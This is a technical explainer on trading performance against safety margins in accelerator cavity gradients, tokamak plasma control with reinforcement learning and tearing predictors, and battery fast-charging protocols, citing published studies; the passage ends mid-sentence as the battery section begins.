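The Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility (CEBAF) sends electrons up to five and a half times around a racetrack-shaped loop with a straight accelerator, called a linac, on each long side. The electrons then go to one of four halls, where physicists use them to study atomic nuclei. Each linac has 200 superconducting cavities, hollow metal chambers in which radio waves push the electrons forward. Each group of eight cavities sits in a cryomodule, where liquid helium keeps them about 2 degrees above absolute zero.

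Operators set each cavity's gradient G, the energy it adds per metre, in megavolts per metre (MV/m). A cavity of length l adds G × l million electronvolts (MeV), so the linac adds

E = G₁l₁ + G₂l₂ + … + G₂₀₀l₂₀₀

The cavities are 0.5 or 0.7 metres long. The total energy they give the beam has to be almost exactly what the experiments require, because the beam goes off course if its energy is wrong. *Harnessing the Power of Gradient-Based Simulations for Multi-Objective Optimization in Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2024) gives the north linac a target of 1,050 MeV, with a tolerance of 2 MeV. If a cavity fails, the others have to supply its share.

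A huge number of combinations of gradients meet the target, but their side effects differ. Radio power heats the helium, and doubling a cavity's gradient produces at least four times the heat. Strong fields also pull electrons out of the cavity walls (field emission). In the older cavities, these electrons charge a ceramic window about 8 centimetres from the beam until it discharges in an arc. When a detector senses the arc, it shuts off the cavity and the beam stops, which is called a trip.

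In *Superconducting radio-frequency cavity fault classification using machine learning at Jefferson Laboratory* (2020), Tennant, Carpenter and colleagues report an average of 4.1 radio-frequency trips an hour in 2019. These trips interrupted the beam for 58 minutes a day, or about 35 seconds per trip. Physicists also discard the data from the 30 seconds before each trip and the 30 seconds after recovery, which removes roughly another 98 minutes of data a day.

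Arcs cause only some of these trips. In the newest cryomodules, called C100s because each can add about 100 MeV, a vibration that changes a cavity's length by a few tens of nanometres can also cause a trip. Whatever the cause, operators can reduce the trip rate only by lowering the gradient. Tennant and colleagues write that CEBAF has little or no gradient to spare, so reducing the trip rate also reduces the beam energy.

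### An exponential cost for each cavity

Benesch (2015), in *A longitudinal study of field emission in CEBAF's SRF cavities 1995-2015*, analysed more than 400,000 arcs and fitted an exponential curve to each cavity's history. In the form that Rajput and colleagues use, the curve is

T = exp(A + B(G − F))

Here T is the cavity's expected number of trips per second, G is its gradient, and A is −10.268 for every cavity. The fault gradient F and the slope B are fitted for each cavity. When G = F, the exponent is A and T is about 0.0000347 per second, so F is the gradient at which the cavity trips about once every 8 hours. B measures how steeply the trip rate rises with gradient. If B is 1, each additional MV/m multiplies the rate by about 2.7.

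With B = 1, a cavity trips 2.7 times a day at 0.1 MV/m below F and about once a week at 3 MV/m below F. Under a hard limit of G ≤ F, both settings would be equally acceptable. A cavity can also run above F, but it trips more often there.

The best way to share a fixed energy between two cavities follows from the formula. Suppose they have equal lengths and their gradients must add up to 16 MV/m. Raising G₁ slightly increases the first cavity's trip rate by B₁T₁ per MV/m, because the slope of an exponential is proportional to its height. G₂ has to fall by the same amount, which reduces the second cavity's rate by B₂T₂ per MV/m. If B₁T₁ is the smaller of the two, shifting gradient to the first cavity reduces the total, and if it is the larger, shifting gradient away does. The total is lowest when

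B₁T₁ = B₂T₂

This is an interior optimum for the split, since neither cavity is at a limit of its own, although the energy requirement remains active.

Let the first cavity have F = 10 and B = 1, and the second F = 8 and B = 2.

| G₁ | G₂ | Trips a day, first cavity | Trips a day, second cavity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 8.9 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

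In the middle row, B₁T₁ is 1 × 1.0 and B₂T₂ is 2 × 0.5, so the condition holds. The cavity with the steeper curve should trip half as often. Both cavities stay at or below F in all three rows, and the best row leaves margins of 1.1 and 0.9 MV/m.

The remaining margin depends on how much energy the experiments require. If the gradients have to add up to 17, the best split is about 9.6 and 7.4, with 2.9 trips a day. At 18, it is 10.2 and 7.8, with 5.7 trips a day, and the first cavity is above its fault gradient. The exponential penalty divides the available margin efficiently between the cavities but does not guarantee any margin.

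In *Continuous wave superconducting radio frequency electron linac for nuclear physics research*, Reece (2016) writes that the trip models made it possible to get the most energy without exceeding a maximum tolerable trip rate. With that goal, the tolerable rate becomes an active constraint.

### Limits that the formula still needs

CEBAF's control software combines the exponential penalty with hard limits. It chooses the gradients that minimise the trip rate while keeping each cavity's gradient below a maximum that operators have learned from experience (Adderley, Ahmed and colleagues, *The Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility at 12 GeV*, 2024).

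Hard limits are useful partly because the formula treats each cavity separately, but Benesch found that some cavities cause arcs in their neighbours, which he calls fratricide. When one cavity ran above 9 MV/m, a nearby cavity's trip rate stopped depending on its own gradient, so the laboratory capped the first cavity at 8.5 MV/m.

A cavity can also get worse suddenly, which makes its fitted F too high. Benesch counted 410 abrupt changes across 338 cavities between 1995 and 2012, or about two a month. Of these, 145 happened while the beam was running and reduced the affected cavities' performance by an average of 15 per cent. One cavity at 8.1 MV/m went from tripping about every 22 hours to tripping about every 8 minutes. Until someone refits the curve, an optimiser will keep assigning such a cavity a gradient that is far too high.

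### The trade-off between heat and trips

The split that minimises trips usually differs from the one that minimises heat. If the two cavities in the example are otherwise identical, their heat is proportional to G₁² + G₂², which is lowest at 8 and 8, while trips are lowest at 8.9 and 7.1. Every split between these two lies on the Pareto front, because reducing either heat or trips increases the other. The split of 10 and 6 is not on the front, since 8.9 and 7.1 gives both less heat and fewer trips. Moving from 8 and 8 to 8.9 and 7.1 adds just over 1 per cent to the heat and cuts the trips by more than half.

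Rajput and colleagues looked for this front with 8, 16, 32 and 200 cavities, each time with a narrow band for the total energy. They compared four methods, with 16 runs of each:

- a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the better settings in a large population;
- Bayesian optimisation, with a separate surrogate model for each objective and for the constraints;
- ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a policy for choosing gradients by trial and error;
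- differentiable reinforcement learning, which also uses the simulation's equations to calculate how each change affects the result.

With 8 and 16 cavities, all four methods found similar fronts. With 32 and 200, only the genetic algorithm and the differentiable method converged in the time available, and the differentiable method was the fastest with 200. For the full linac, the other two methods produced only settings outside the energy band, and even extensive random sampling did not find a valid setting. Bayesian optimisation's poor result is not very surprising with so many variables. It needed the fewest trials on the small problems, but that matters little when each simulated trial takes almost no time.

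Rajput and colleagues scored the fronts for the full linac using ranges of 2,380 to 2,530 for heat and 1 to 6 for the trip rate. If the front spans most of those ranges, operators could reduce trips several-fold for about 6 per cent more heat, the same pattern as in the two-cavity example.

The whole study ran on a surrogate model built from equations for heat, trips and energy and fitted to past data. The model assumes a fixed electrical quality for each cavity, because measuring it interrupts the beam. The heat predictions would be fairly easy to check on the real machine, since the cooling system shows changes quickly. Trip rates would be much harder to check, because a cavity that trips once a day has to run unchanged for weeks before anyone can estimate its rate accurately. Rajput and colleagues accept that the rates would have to come from historical fits.

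In a follow-up using the same simulated accelerator, *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls*, Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025) added a model that learns how the gradients determine the energy and steers the search towards settings that meet the target. They tested it on 197 cavities of the north linac with three objectives: heat, trips and the two combined. The version with a neural network met the energy target in every run. Standard reinforcement learning missed it in every run for two of the objectives and in about half the runs for the third.

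On the problem with eight cavities, the standard method quickly settled at the lower edge of the permitted energy band. Heat and trips both increase with gradient, so minimising them leads to the lowest energy allowed.

### Radiation and the damaged valves

None of these objectives includes radiation. *Data-Driven Gradient Optimization for Field Emission Management in a Superconducting Radio-Frequency Linac* (Goldenberg, Ahammed and colleagues, 2024) explains how it arises. Some of the electrons that escape from a cavity wall leave the cavity, and the next cavities accelerate them. In one test, they travelled more than 100 metres, through 14 cryomodules. When they hit metal, they can produce gamma rays and neutrons and make the equipment radioactive.

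The problem became much worse after the laboratory doubled CEBAF's energy from 6 to 12 billion electronvolts (GeV). With the cavities on, dose rates 30 centimetres from the beamline have reached 10 rem an hour from neutrons and 100 rem an hour from gamma rays. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose to the body.) The laboratory must post a warning wherever the rate exceeds 0.005 rem an hour. Before the upgrade, the radioactivity left in the equipment was usually too weak to require one. Now parts of both linacs need the warning for days or weeks after a shutdown begins, which limits repairs and exposes workers to more radiation.

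The radiation also damages magnets, cables and especially the vacuum valves between cryomodules. It makes the valves' seals, which are made of a synthetic rubber called Viton, brittle. Most of the valves in both linacs now leak. Particles from the damaged seals drift into the cavities, where they create new points of field emission, even at very low gradients. The additional emission produces more radiation, which can damage more seals.

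Reasonable evidence supports the individual steps. Adderley and colleagues report that an inspection found titanium and tantalum particles, typical of a pump at one end of a cryomodule, in all four cavities sampled, including two at the far end. In a laboratory test, a valve from the north linac shed particles up to 2 micrometres across, while a freshly rebuilt valve shed no detectable particles in up to 1,000 cycles. Adderley and colleagues consider moving particles a driving mechanism behind CEBAF's energy loss, but note that nobody had yet observed the particles moving in the accelerator. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the valves. Trips may also contribute, because a fault can make the valves close, and the shock can dislodge particles.

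The C100 cryomodules averaged 113 MeV each in their commissioning tests. In autumn 2022, nine of them averaged 86 MeV, and most of the nine produced substantial radiation from field emission. Early in the 12 GeV programme, operators already had to reduce the C100 cavities to about 80 per cent of their design energy. They raised the gradients of the older cavities to compensate, which caused more trips. To reduce the trips, they lowered the energy delivered to the hall with the highest-energy beam from 12.0 to 11.6 GeV.

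### Why the trip rate missed the radiation

For a long time, CEBAF did not measure the radiation from field emission. Its older monitors were designed to detect the large bursts of radiation that occur when the beam hits something and to stop the beam, much like the interlocks on the proton accelerators. They were not suited to tracking the weaker, steady radiation from the cavities.

In the original cavities, the trip rate was a partial substitute for measuring field emission. Emitted electrons charged the ceramic window, which led to arcs, so a setting with few arcs probably had modest emission too. The laboratory later rebuilt ten of the worst cryomodules, moving the windows further away and adding a bend so that electrons could no longer fly straight from the cavity to the window. Benesch reports that only two of the 80 cavities in these cryomodules have shown any sign of charging since.

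This was an improvement, but it also weakened the connection between arcs and emission, because a rebuilt cavity can emit electrons without causing arcs. The formula then includes almost no penalty for raising that cavity's gradient, so an optimiser that minimises arcs will tend to raise the gradient until it reaches another limit. The engineers who commissioned the C100s had a separate safeguard, an administrative limit of 25 MV/m intended to prevent new emission points from forming.

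Each linac now has 13 newer detectors that continuously measure neutrons and gamma rays. Even these cannot easily show which of the 200 cavities is causing the radiation, partly because the electrons can travel far before they hit anything.

### Moving gradient away from the emitters

Goldenberg and colleagues used the new detectors to reduce the radiation in the south linac. On 9 May 2024 they varied the gradients with no beam in the machine and recorded 5,880 samples. They then trained a small neural network for each detector to predict the neutron and gamma dose rates from the gradients of the 16 nearest cavities and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

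A genetic algorithm searched for gradients that would minimise the predicted radiation. It could lower each cavity's gradient by up to 3 MV/m or raise it by up to 0.5 MV/m, and the total energy had to stay within 0.5 MeV of the target. Goldenberg and colleagues also rewarded higher energy within that band so that not every solution would lie at the minimum allowed energy. This reward is a small margin term, which offsets the tendency to settle at the limit that Colen and colleagues later saw in their standard method.

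The chosen solution lowered the gradients of a few C100 cavities by the full 3 MV/m and slightly raised those of many older cavities. A C100 cavity is 0.7 metres long, so lowering its gradient by 3 MV/m removes 2.1 MeV. An older cavity is 0.5 metres long, so raising its gradient by 0.5 MV/m adds only 0.25 MeV. At least nine older cavities must therefore be raised by that amount to make up for one lowered C100 cavity.

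On 19 May they applied the new gradients to the accelerator. The dose rates below are totals over the 13 detectors.

| | Neutrons, rem/h | Gamma rays, rem/h | Predicted trips an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before | 19.0 | 300 | |
| Measured after | 10.5 (−45%) | 176 (−41%) | |
| Predicted before | 18.6 | 241 | 4.27 |
| Predicted after | 7.5 (−60%) | 98 (−59%) | 6.92 |
| Second solution, predicted only | 11.7 (−37%) | 159 (−34%) | 4.27 |

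The reductions of 45 and 41 per cent were measured on the real machine. They improve on what the operators had already achieved by working to limit radiation throughout that run.

The neural networks had predicted about 60 per cent. Such overestimates are common when an optimiser relies on a fitted model, because it favours settings where the model's errors look like improvements. Goldenberg and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the algorithm minimise the uncertainty too. But the accelerator had also changed since the training data were collected. A new source of emission became active between 9 and 14 May, yet the uncertainty estimates hardly increased.

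The first search's objective included only radiation, which the earlier objective had ignored, and so left out trips. When Goldenberg and colleagues later put the new gradients into the trip formula, the predicted rate rose from 4.27 to 6.92 trips an hour. If each extra trip lasted as long as the average trip in 2019, about 37 more minutes of beam time would be lost each day.

They then ran the search again with trips as an additional objective, and allowed increases of up to 1 MV/m so that the search could avoid the less stable cavities. One solution kept the trip rate at 4.27 an hour while reducing neutrons by 37 per cent and gamma rays by 34 per cent. These figures are predictions, and nobody has measured the radiation at those settings. If the networks overestimated the benefit by the same proportion as before, the real reductions would be about 28 and 24 per cent. The error may well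 be smaller, because this solution makes less drastic changes than the earlier one.

Redistributing gradient should slow the damage to the valves, although a one-day test cannot show by how much. Redistribution does not remove particles already in the cavities. Jefferson Lab has started replacing the Viton valves with all-metal ones. It also plans to replace or upgrade seven old cryomodules and refurbish five C100s over five years, so that CEBAF can run at 12 GeV even when an entire C100 is out of service.

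## Plasma pressure in a tokamak and the threshold in the reward

CEBAF's trip formula gives each cavity a penalty that rises smoothly with its gradient. By contrast, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller whose score rises with the plasma pressure in a tokamak as long as the predicted risk of an instability stays below a threshold. The threshold sets the margin, and they tested three values on a real tokamak.

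### Pressure and the tearing instability

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Hydrogen nuclei that collide fast enough fuse and release energy. This happens more often in a hot, dense plasma, so researchers want as much plasma pressure as the magnetic field can hold. They usually quote the normalised pressure:

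β_N = β a B / I

Here β is the plasma's pressure as a percentage of the magnetic field's pressure, a is half the thickness of the plasma ring in metres, B is the field in tesla, and I is the current through the plasma in millions of amperes. A plasma with more current for its size and field can withstand more pressure, so the scaling makes machines comparable. Seo and colleagues worked at DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States, where a is 0.67 metres. At the machine's full field of 2.2 tesla and full current of 2 million amperes, a β_N of 2.3 corresponds to a plasma pressure of about 3 per cent of the field's.

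The fusion gain, the ratio of fusion power to external heating power, is proportional to β_N/q². The safety factor q, measured here near the plasma's edge, is the number of times a magnetic field line goes the long way round the ring for each turn the short way. Lowering q from 4 to 3 raises the gain by about 78 per cent at the same β_N.

Higher pressure and a lower q both make a tearing instability more likely. The field lines normally lie on nested surfaces, like the layers of an onion. Where q equals a simple ratio such as 2, the plasma's electrical resistance lets the lines break and rejoin, forming separate loops called islands. The plasma then loses energy and often disrupts, meaning it suddenly loses its heat and current. Seo and colleagues write that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner wall of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

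The gain therefore rises with pressure until the plasma tears, and by then the run is usually lost. No instrument measures how close the plasma is to tearing. The pressure at which it tears depends on how temperature, density and rotation vary across the plasma, and changes during a run. Under some conditions, lowering the pressure also causes tearing. Physics simulations of the instability take far too long to guide a run that lasts a few seconds.

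### A reward with a threshold

Seo and colleagues instead trained a neural network on past DIII-D runs. It uses the state of the plasma and the planned control settings to predict β_N and a score called tearability, T, 25 milliseconds ahead. T lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means tearing is more likely.

They then used this network as a simulator in which to train the controller, a second network, by reinforcement learning. The controller receives profiles of electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure across the plasma. It sets the power of the heating beams and the plasma's triangularity, which describes how D-shaped its cross-section is. During training it adjusts its choices to increase this reward:

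R = β_N, if T < k

R = k − T, otherwise

The researchers choose the threshold k before training. To see its effect, suppose, as an invented example, that T = β_N − 1.6 over the relevant range.

| β_N | T | Reward, k = 0.2 | Reward, k = 0.5 | Reward, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

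The best pressure is just under 1.8 for k = 0.2, just under 2.1 for k = 0.5 and just under 2.3 for k = 0.7. Raising k by 0.1 allows 0.1 more β_N, so the threshold has a multiplier of 1 in this example.

Below k, tearability has no effect on the reward, so the reward acts much like the constraint T < k, and the controller can gain by letting T rise toward k. The main deterrent to crossing the threshold is losing the pressure reward, which is about 2, whereas at k = 0.5 the term k − T can subtract at most 0.5. The term is still useful above the threshold because it makes the reward increase as T falls, which guides the controller back toward k.

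Seo and colleagues tested the trained controller in simulation on 1,000 plasma states from past experiments, with the threshold k set to 0.5. As expected from the reward, the controller raised the pressure in 90.7 per cent of the states below the threshold and lowered tearability in 98.6 per cent of those above it.

### Three thresholds on DIII-D

In experiments on the real tokamak, Seo and colleagues kept q near 3 and the beams' twisting force on the plasma low, as planned for ITER. These conditions make tearing especially likely.

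| Control | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| conventional, high target | β_N of 2.3 until the plasma tore | tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| conventional, low target | β_N of 1.7 | stable |
| learned, k = 0.2 | held back early in the run | large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| learned, k = 0.5 | higher in total over the run than with the low target | stable to the planned end |
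| learned, k = 0.7 | pushed harder than at the lower thresholds before 3.5 s | stable to the planned end |

In the conventional runs, holding β_N at a fixed, cautious 1.7 instead of 2.3 lowers the fusion gain by about a quarter at the same q. The controller with k = 0.5 recovered some of that loss by adjusting the beams and the plasma's shape as the stability boundary moved. The network's estimate of tearability stayed just below 0.5 until the end.

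Surprisingly, the most cautious threshold failed. With k = 0.2, the controller kept tearability below 0.2 for five seconds, often by reducing the beam power. But the operators had set a minimum beam power, because a plasma with too little heating drops out of the high-confinement mode, in which it holds its heat well. The network predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the power, but it was already at the minimum.

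The controller had gained margin in tearability by giving up margin in beam power. Seo and colleagues had left the minimum beam power out of the simulator, so the controller was never trained with that limit. They conclude that stable operation needs a threshold that is neither too low nor too high. That seems reasonable, but the right value probably also depends on the minimum beam power, and a single run at each threshold cannot show whether 0.5 is safer than 0.7.

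In the session, every run before the learned controller took over disrupted except the one at 1.7. Only two later runs disrupted: the one with k = 0.2 and one in which control of the plasma current failed for an unrelated reason. This is encouraging but not a controlled comparison, because all the runs with the learned controller came later, and in some of the earlier runs the plasma tore before the controller was due to start.

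### Margin measured in a predictor's output

A tenth of a point of tearability does not represent a fixed amount of margin, unlike a degree in a reactor, which means the same at 170 °C as at 120 °C. Nor can the score be a literal probability. If 0.7 meant a 70 per cent chance of tearing 25 milliseconds later, and successive intervals were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of plasmas would last a tenth of a second at that score. Yet the run with k = 0.7 stayed near 0.7 from 3.5 seconds to its planned end. The network may be pessimistic under those conditions, which would make the real margin larger than the score suggests, but it may be optimistic under others.

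The predictor itself produced the estimate that tearability stayed below 0.5, so the estimate cannot confirm that the margin was real. The magnetic sensors provide better evidence. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues report that the sensors detected no tearing in the controlled run.

The score also covers only the onset of tearing. In the conventional run at 2.3, estimated tearability returned to zero after 2.7 seconds, when the plasma had already torn and was 0.4 seconds from disrupting. A controller that relied on the score alone would have been rewarded for adding pressure at that point. A machine that uses this reward therefore needs a separate detector for tearing that has already begun.

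Seo and colleagues call the predictor a black box that cannot explain the cause of an instability. They also tested how measurement errors affect it. A 10 per cent error in electron temperature changed the tearability score by about 10 per cent on average, and the same error in density changed it by about 20 per cent. If those percentages are relative to the score, a density error could mean that a reading of 0.5 should be 0.6. The score still rose and fell over time in much the same way.

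Seo and colleagues compared the inputs from the controller's runs with the training data to check whether it had operated in unfamiliar conditions, and found them neither too close to the centre of the data nor too far from it. That supports the results of this session. But checking the range of each input can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, and a controller rewarded for high pressure will tend to steer the plasma towards states where the predictor underestimates the risk. The search at CEBAF had a similar problem with its radiation networks. Seo and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

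The failures of a later predictor for DIII-D are easier to trace. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained it on 6,050 runs, 1,476 of them with tearing. Given one case that led to tearing and one that did not, it rated the first as riskier about 85 per cent of the time. In an experiment on the machine, it correctly predicted the outcomes of nine of 11 runs. In the other two, run at lower plasma current, a different instability developed and triggered the tearing. The predictor had no direct information about that instability because Farre-Kaga and colleagues had excluded magnetic fluctuations from its inputs, having used those signals to label the training data.

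That experiment kept its margin by redirecting microwaves, without changing the beam power. Microwaves aimed at the surface where q is 2 can drive current there and stabilise it. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the rule, in which one microwave source switches to this task when the predicted probability of tearing passes 10 per cent and another joins it at 20 per cent. The switching prevented tearing in three runs under conditions that had previously led to it, but the redirected microwaves drove less current elsewhere in the plasma.

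PACMAN, the software used in this experiment, also restricts every command from the learned controller to a fixed range. These limits protect the machine when a network outputs a bad command, but a controller trained without them can have the same problem as the one with k = 0.2. One of PACMAN's other controllers avoids this by including the hardware limits in its optimisation.

Bayesian optimisation has had more mixed results on the same machine. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) reports tearing in 4 of 8 runs that used the method, compared with 47 of 61 similar past runs (77 per cent). If the true rate were still 77 per cent, at least four of eight runs would avoid tearing by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

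### Learned ramp-downs at TCV

The end of a run carries its own risk. Operators ramp the plasma current down to remove energy safely, but doing so pushes the plasma towards several stability limits at once. One of them is the density limit, beyond which the plasma's edge cools abruptly and the plasma loses confinement or becomes unstable. Operators usually estimate it with the Greenwald formula:

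n_G = I / (πa²)

Here n_G is the highest expected density, in units of 10²⁰ electrons per cubic metre. In TCV, a smaller tokamak in Lausanne, a plasma with a current of 140,000 amperes and a minor radius of 0.21 metres has a limit of about 1.0. At half the current, the limit is 0.5. The Greenwald fraction is the density divided by n_G, and it rises towards 1 if the density does not fall as fast as the current.

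In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design ramp-downs in advance. They trained a simulator, which combines simple physics with neural networks, on 311 past ramp-downs, only five of them at high performance. The learning algorithm then tried ramp-downs in the simulator, and the team programmed the best one into the tokamak. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (2024) had tested the approach only in simulation.

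The reward subtracts points for elapsed time, remaining current and stored energy, and for crossing limits. The Greenwald fraction has a soft limit of 0.8, with a penalty weight of 1,000, and a hard limit of 1.0, with a weight of 50,000. Having two limits makes the penalty more gradual than the single threshold at DIII-D, but a ramp-down that stays at 0.79 still loses no more points for density than one that stays at 0.5.

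A penalty applies only if more than 5 per cent of simulated ramp-downs, each with randomly varied conditions, cross the limit. Like the confidence-based safe sets on the proton accelerator, this rule adds back-off where the outcome is uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose not to require every simulated ramp-down to stay within the limit because the ramp-downs would then have been too slow.

The rule covers only the uncertainties that the researchers put into the simulator. In one early run on the real machine, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. The plasma's tendency to drift vertically grew about tenfold, and the plasma moved into the wall. Wang and colleagues then added gap errors to the simulator and designed a new ramp-down. A later run had similar errors, but the tendency to drift did not grow sharply. With no gap error, the earlier design was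 more stable than the new one and had a larger calculated margin, but a small control error was enough to remove that margin.

On the final day, all four ramp-downs brought the current below the target of 40,000 amperes before the plasma ended. Two started at 170,000 amperes, about 20 per cent higher than the earlier runs, and the team had no ramp-down data at that current. In one of these, the current fell immediately while the Greenwald fraction stayed roughly constant, much as the best feed in the semi-batch reactor kept Tcf constant. The other survived a loss of beam power and a tearing instability that the simulator did not include. Nine runs, two of them lost to an old software fault, are too few to estimate how often the method fails.

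The risk of disruption rises quickly with performance. Wang and colleagues cite experiments at JET, a large European tokamak, in which raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of runs that disrupted from about 20 to 50 per cent. Most of the disruptions happened while operators were ending the run.

A more recent TCV experiment tested an automatic early ramp-down. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports that it worked in simulation but only partly on the machine. The plasma current changed so quickly that it set off the disruption detector, which disabled hardware. As with the beam minimum at DIII-D, a protection outside the controller interfered with an attempt to reach a safer state.

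### A better measure of the density limit

The Greenwald fraction is only a rough predictor of the density limit. In *Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit*, Maris, Rea and colleagues (2026) compared it with a new measure, using data from 325 runs that reached the limit and 4,359 stable runs across five tokamaks. The new measure multiplies three properties of the plasma's edge: how often particles collide, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, and the safety factor. With each measure set to catch 95 per cent of the density limits, the Greenwald fraction gave false alarms in 27 per cent of stable runs and the new measure in 16.6 per cent. The team tested the new measure only on past data and did not use it to control a plasma.

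ITER's apparent margin depends greatly on the choice of measure. ITER's planned Greenwald fraction is 0.85, a level at which plasmas in existing machines have reached the density limit. By the new measure, ITER is far from any density limit in the data because its plasma edge is hot. Maris and colleagues therefore suggest that future reactors could run at higher density, though they advise caution in extrapolating to reactor conditions.

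Fusion power rises with the square of density, so increasing the Greenwald fraction from 0.85 to 1.0 would raise power by about 38 per cent if nothing else changed. A reactor run at 1.0 would have no margin by the old measure and would depend on the new one, which at the 95 per cent setting still misses one density limit in twenty.

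## Battery fast charging: speed or lifetime as the goal

The tokamak controller gained nothing by keeping tearability further below its threshold. An objective that counts the damage itself can lead to very different settings. Batteries allow a fairly direct comparison, because researchers have optimised charging for the same commercial cell, for speed in one study and for lifetime in another.

### What limits the charging current

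A lithium-ion cell charges as lithium ions cross a liquid electrolyte and enter the negative electrode, which is usually graphite. Engineers express the charging current as a C rate. At 1C, a cell charges fully in an hour, and at 8C it would take seven and a half minutes.

The cell in both studies is a small cylinder made by A123 Systems. It holds 1.1 ampere-hours, so 1C is 1.1 amperes, and the manufacturer recommends a maximum of 3.6 volts. *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) reports a measured internal resistance of about 33 milliohms. At 8C this resistance adds roughly 0.29 volts at the terminals, so the cell can reach 3.6 volts long before it is full, and the charger then has to lower the current.

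The resistance also produces heat in proportion to the square of the current. According to *Nonintrusive thermal-wave sensor for operando quantification of degradation in commercial batteries*, charging at a higher temperature reduces lithium plating but speeds up damaging reactions with the electrolyte.

Plating happens when lithium arrives faster than the graphite can absorb it, so some of it settles on the surface as metal. *Microstructure‐Resolved Modeling to Predicting and Regulating Lithium Plating‐Stripping Dynamics on Graphite Electrodes* explains why the damage lasts. Much of the fresh metal can return to use, but some reacts with the electrolyte, and some breaks off or gets trapped under the film that this reaction forms. The cell permanently loses that lithium and some of its capacity. Metal that keeps growing in branches, called dendrites, can cause a short circuit.

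A charger cannot easily detect when plating begins. X-ray and magnetic resonance methods can show it during a charge, but *Lithium‐Ion Battery Safety Evaluation by Quantifying Lithium Plating Degree* describes them as too expensive and demanding for wide industrial use. Engineers therefore often calculate the plating overpotential, a voltage at the graphite surface that indicates plating when it falls below zero. This quantity comes from a model, as does the temperature after a cooling failure in the semi-batch reactor.

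### Charging as fast as the limits allow

The usual charging method applies the maximum current until the cell reaches its maximum voltage, then reduces the current to hold the voltage there. *Bang-Ride Optimal Control* (Shi, Sass and colleagues, 2025) studies the general pattern, in which the current is either at its own limit ("bang") or at the value that holds another constrained quantity, such as voltage, at its limit ("ride").

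This pattern is hard to prove optimal, though it seems obvious because more current means faster charging. Drummond, Courtier and colleagues (2023) first claimed a proof in *Constrained optimal control of monotone systems with applications to battery fast-charging*, then found an error in it. Their corrected result is weaker. It shows that an optimal charge cannot stay clear of every limit from some moment until the end, because a little more current would then improve the charge without breaking any limit. This argument fails earlier in the charge, since extra current might heat the cell enough to break a temperature limit later. Shi and colleagues give further technical conditions under which some constraint is active practically all the time.

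In *Efficient computation of safe, fast charging protocols for multiphase lithium-ion batteries*, Galuppini, Berliner and colleagues (2023) assumed that exactly one limit is active at any moment. This let them simulate the charge in minutes, switching limits whenever the cell reached a new one. They charged a simulated A123 cell to 80 per cent, with the current capped at 8C.

| Limits added to the current limit | Active limits, in order | Charging time |
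|---|---|---|
| voltage | current (111 s), voltage (679 s) | 790 s |
| voltage, power | current (2 s), power (332 s), voltage (527 s) | 862 s |
| voltage, temperature (37 °C) | current (99 s), temperature (195 s), voltage (536 s) | 829 s |
| voltage, plating overpotential | current (112 s), voltage (420 s), plating (225 s) | 758 s |

The temperature limit adds 39 seconds to the charging time, about 5 per cent. When the cell reaches 37 °C, the current drops at once from 8C to about 5C. The plating overpotential is still negative for the last 200 seconds, because this version does not limit it. The version with a plating limit does not limit temperature, and the cell gets as hot as it does with only a voltage limit.

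The last row should be impossible, because adding a limit cannot shorten the fastest permitted charge. The likely cause is the tolerance on the limits, which Galuppini and colleagues set at 3 per cent in that run and 1 per cent in the run with only a voltage limit. This small loosening apparently saved more time than preventing plating added.

Galuppini and colleagues compared the model's voltage with measurements from real cells but did not test the computed protocols on cells. They recommend a back-off from the limits to cover model errors. *An Algorithmic Safety VEST For Li-ion Batteries During Fast Charging* (2021) describes a simulated charge that reaches a longer sequence of limits, on current, voltage, plating, mechanical stress and temperature. The researchers chose values at which all the constraints would become active.

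*Optimizing diffusion-limited transport, with applications to electrochemical systems* (2026) calculates how much time charging at the limits can save. Its optimal charge runs at the maximum current until the lithium concentration at the electrode surface reaches a limit, then holds the concentration there. With parameters for a commercial Sony cell, this takes up to 38 per cent less time than the best constant current that stays within the same limit. A constant current, like the constant feed in the semi-batch reactor, has to be low enough to stay within the limit at the worst moment of the charge. A faster charge can also do less damage. Drummond and colleagues cite an optimised current that reduced charging time by 22 per cent and capacity loss by 26 per cent, compared with the usual method at 2C.

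### Searching for the longest life at a fixed speed

Attia and colleagues fixed the charging time and maximised lifetime. They defined cycle life as the number of charges and discharges before the cell's capacity falls below 80 per cent of its nominal value. Every protocol had to charge the cell from empty to 80 per cent in ten minutes, using four steps of constant current that each added 20 per cent:

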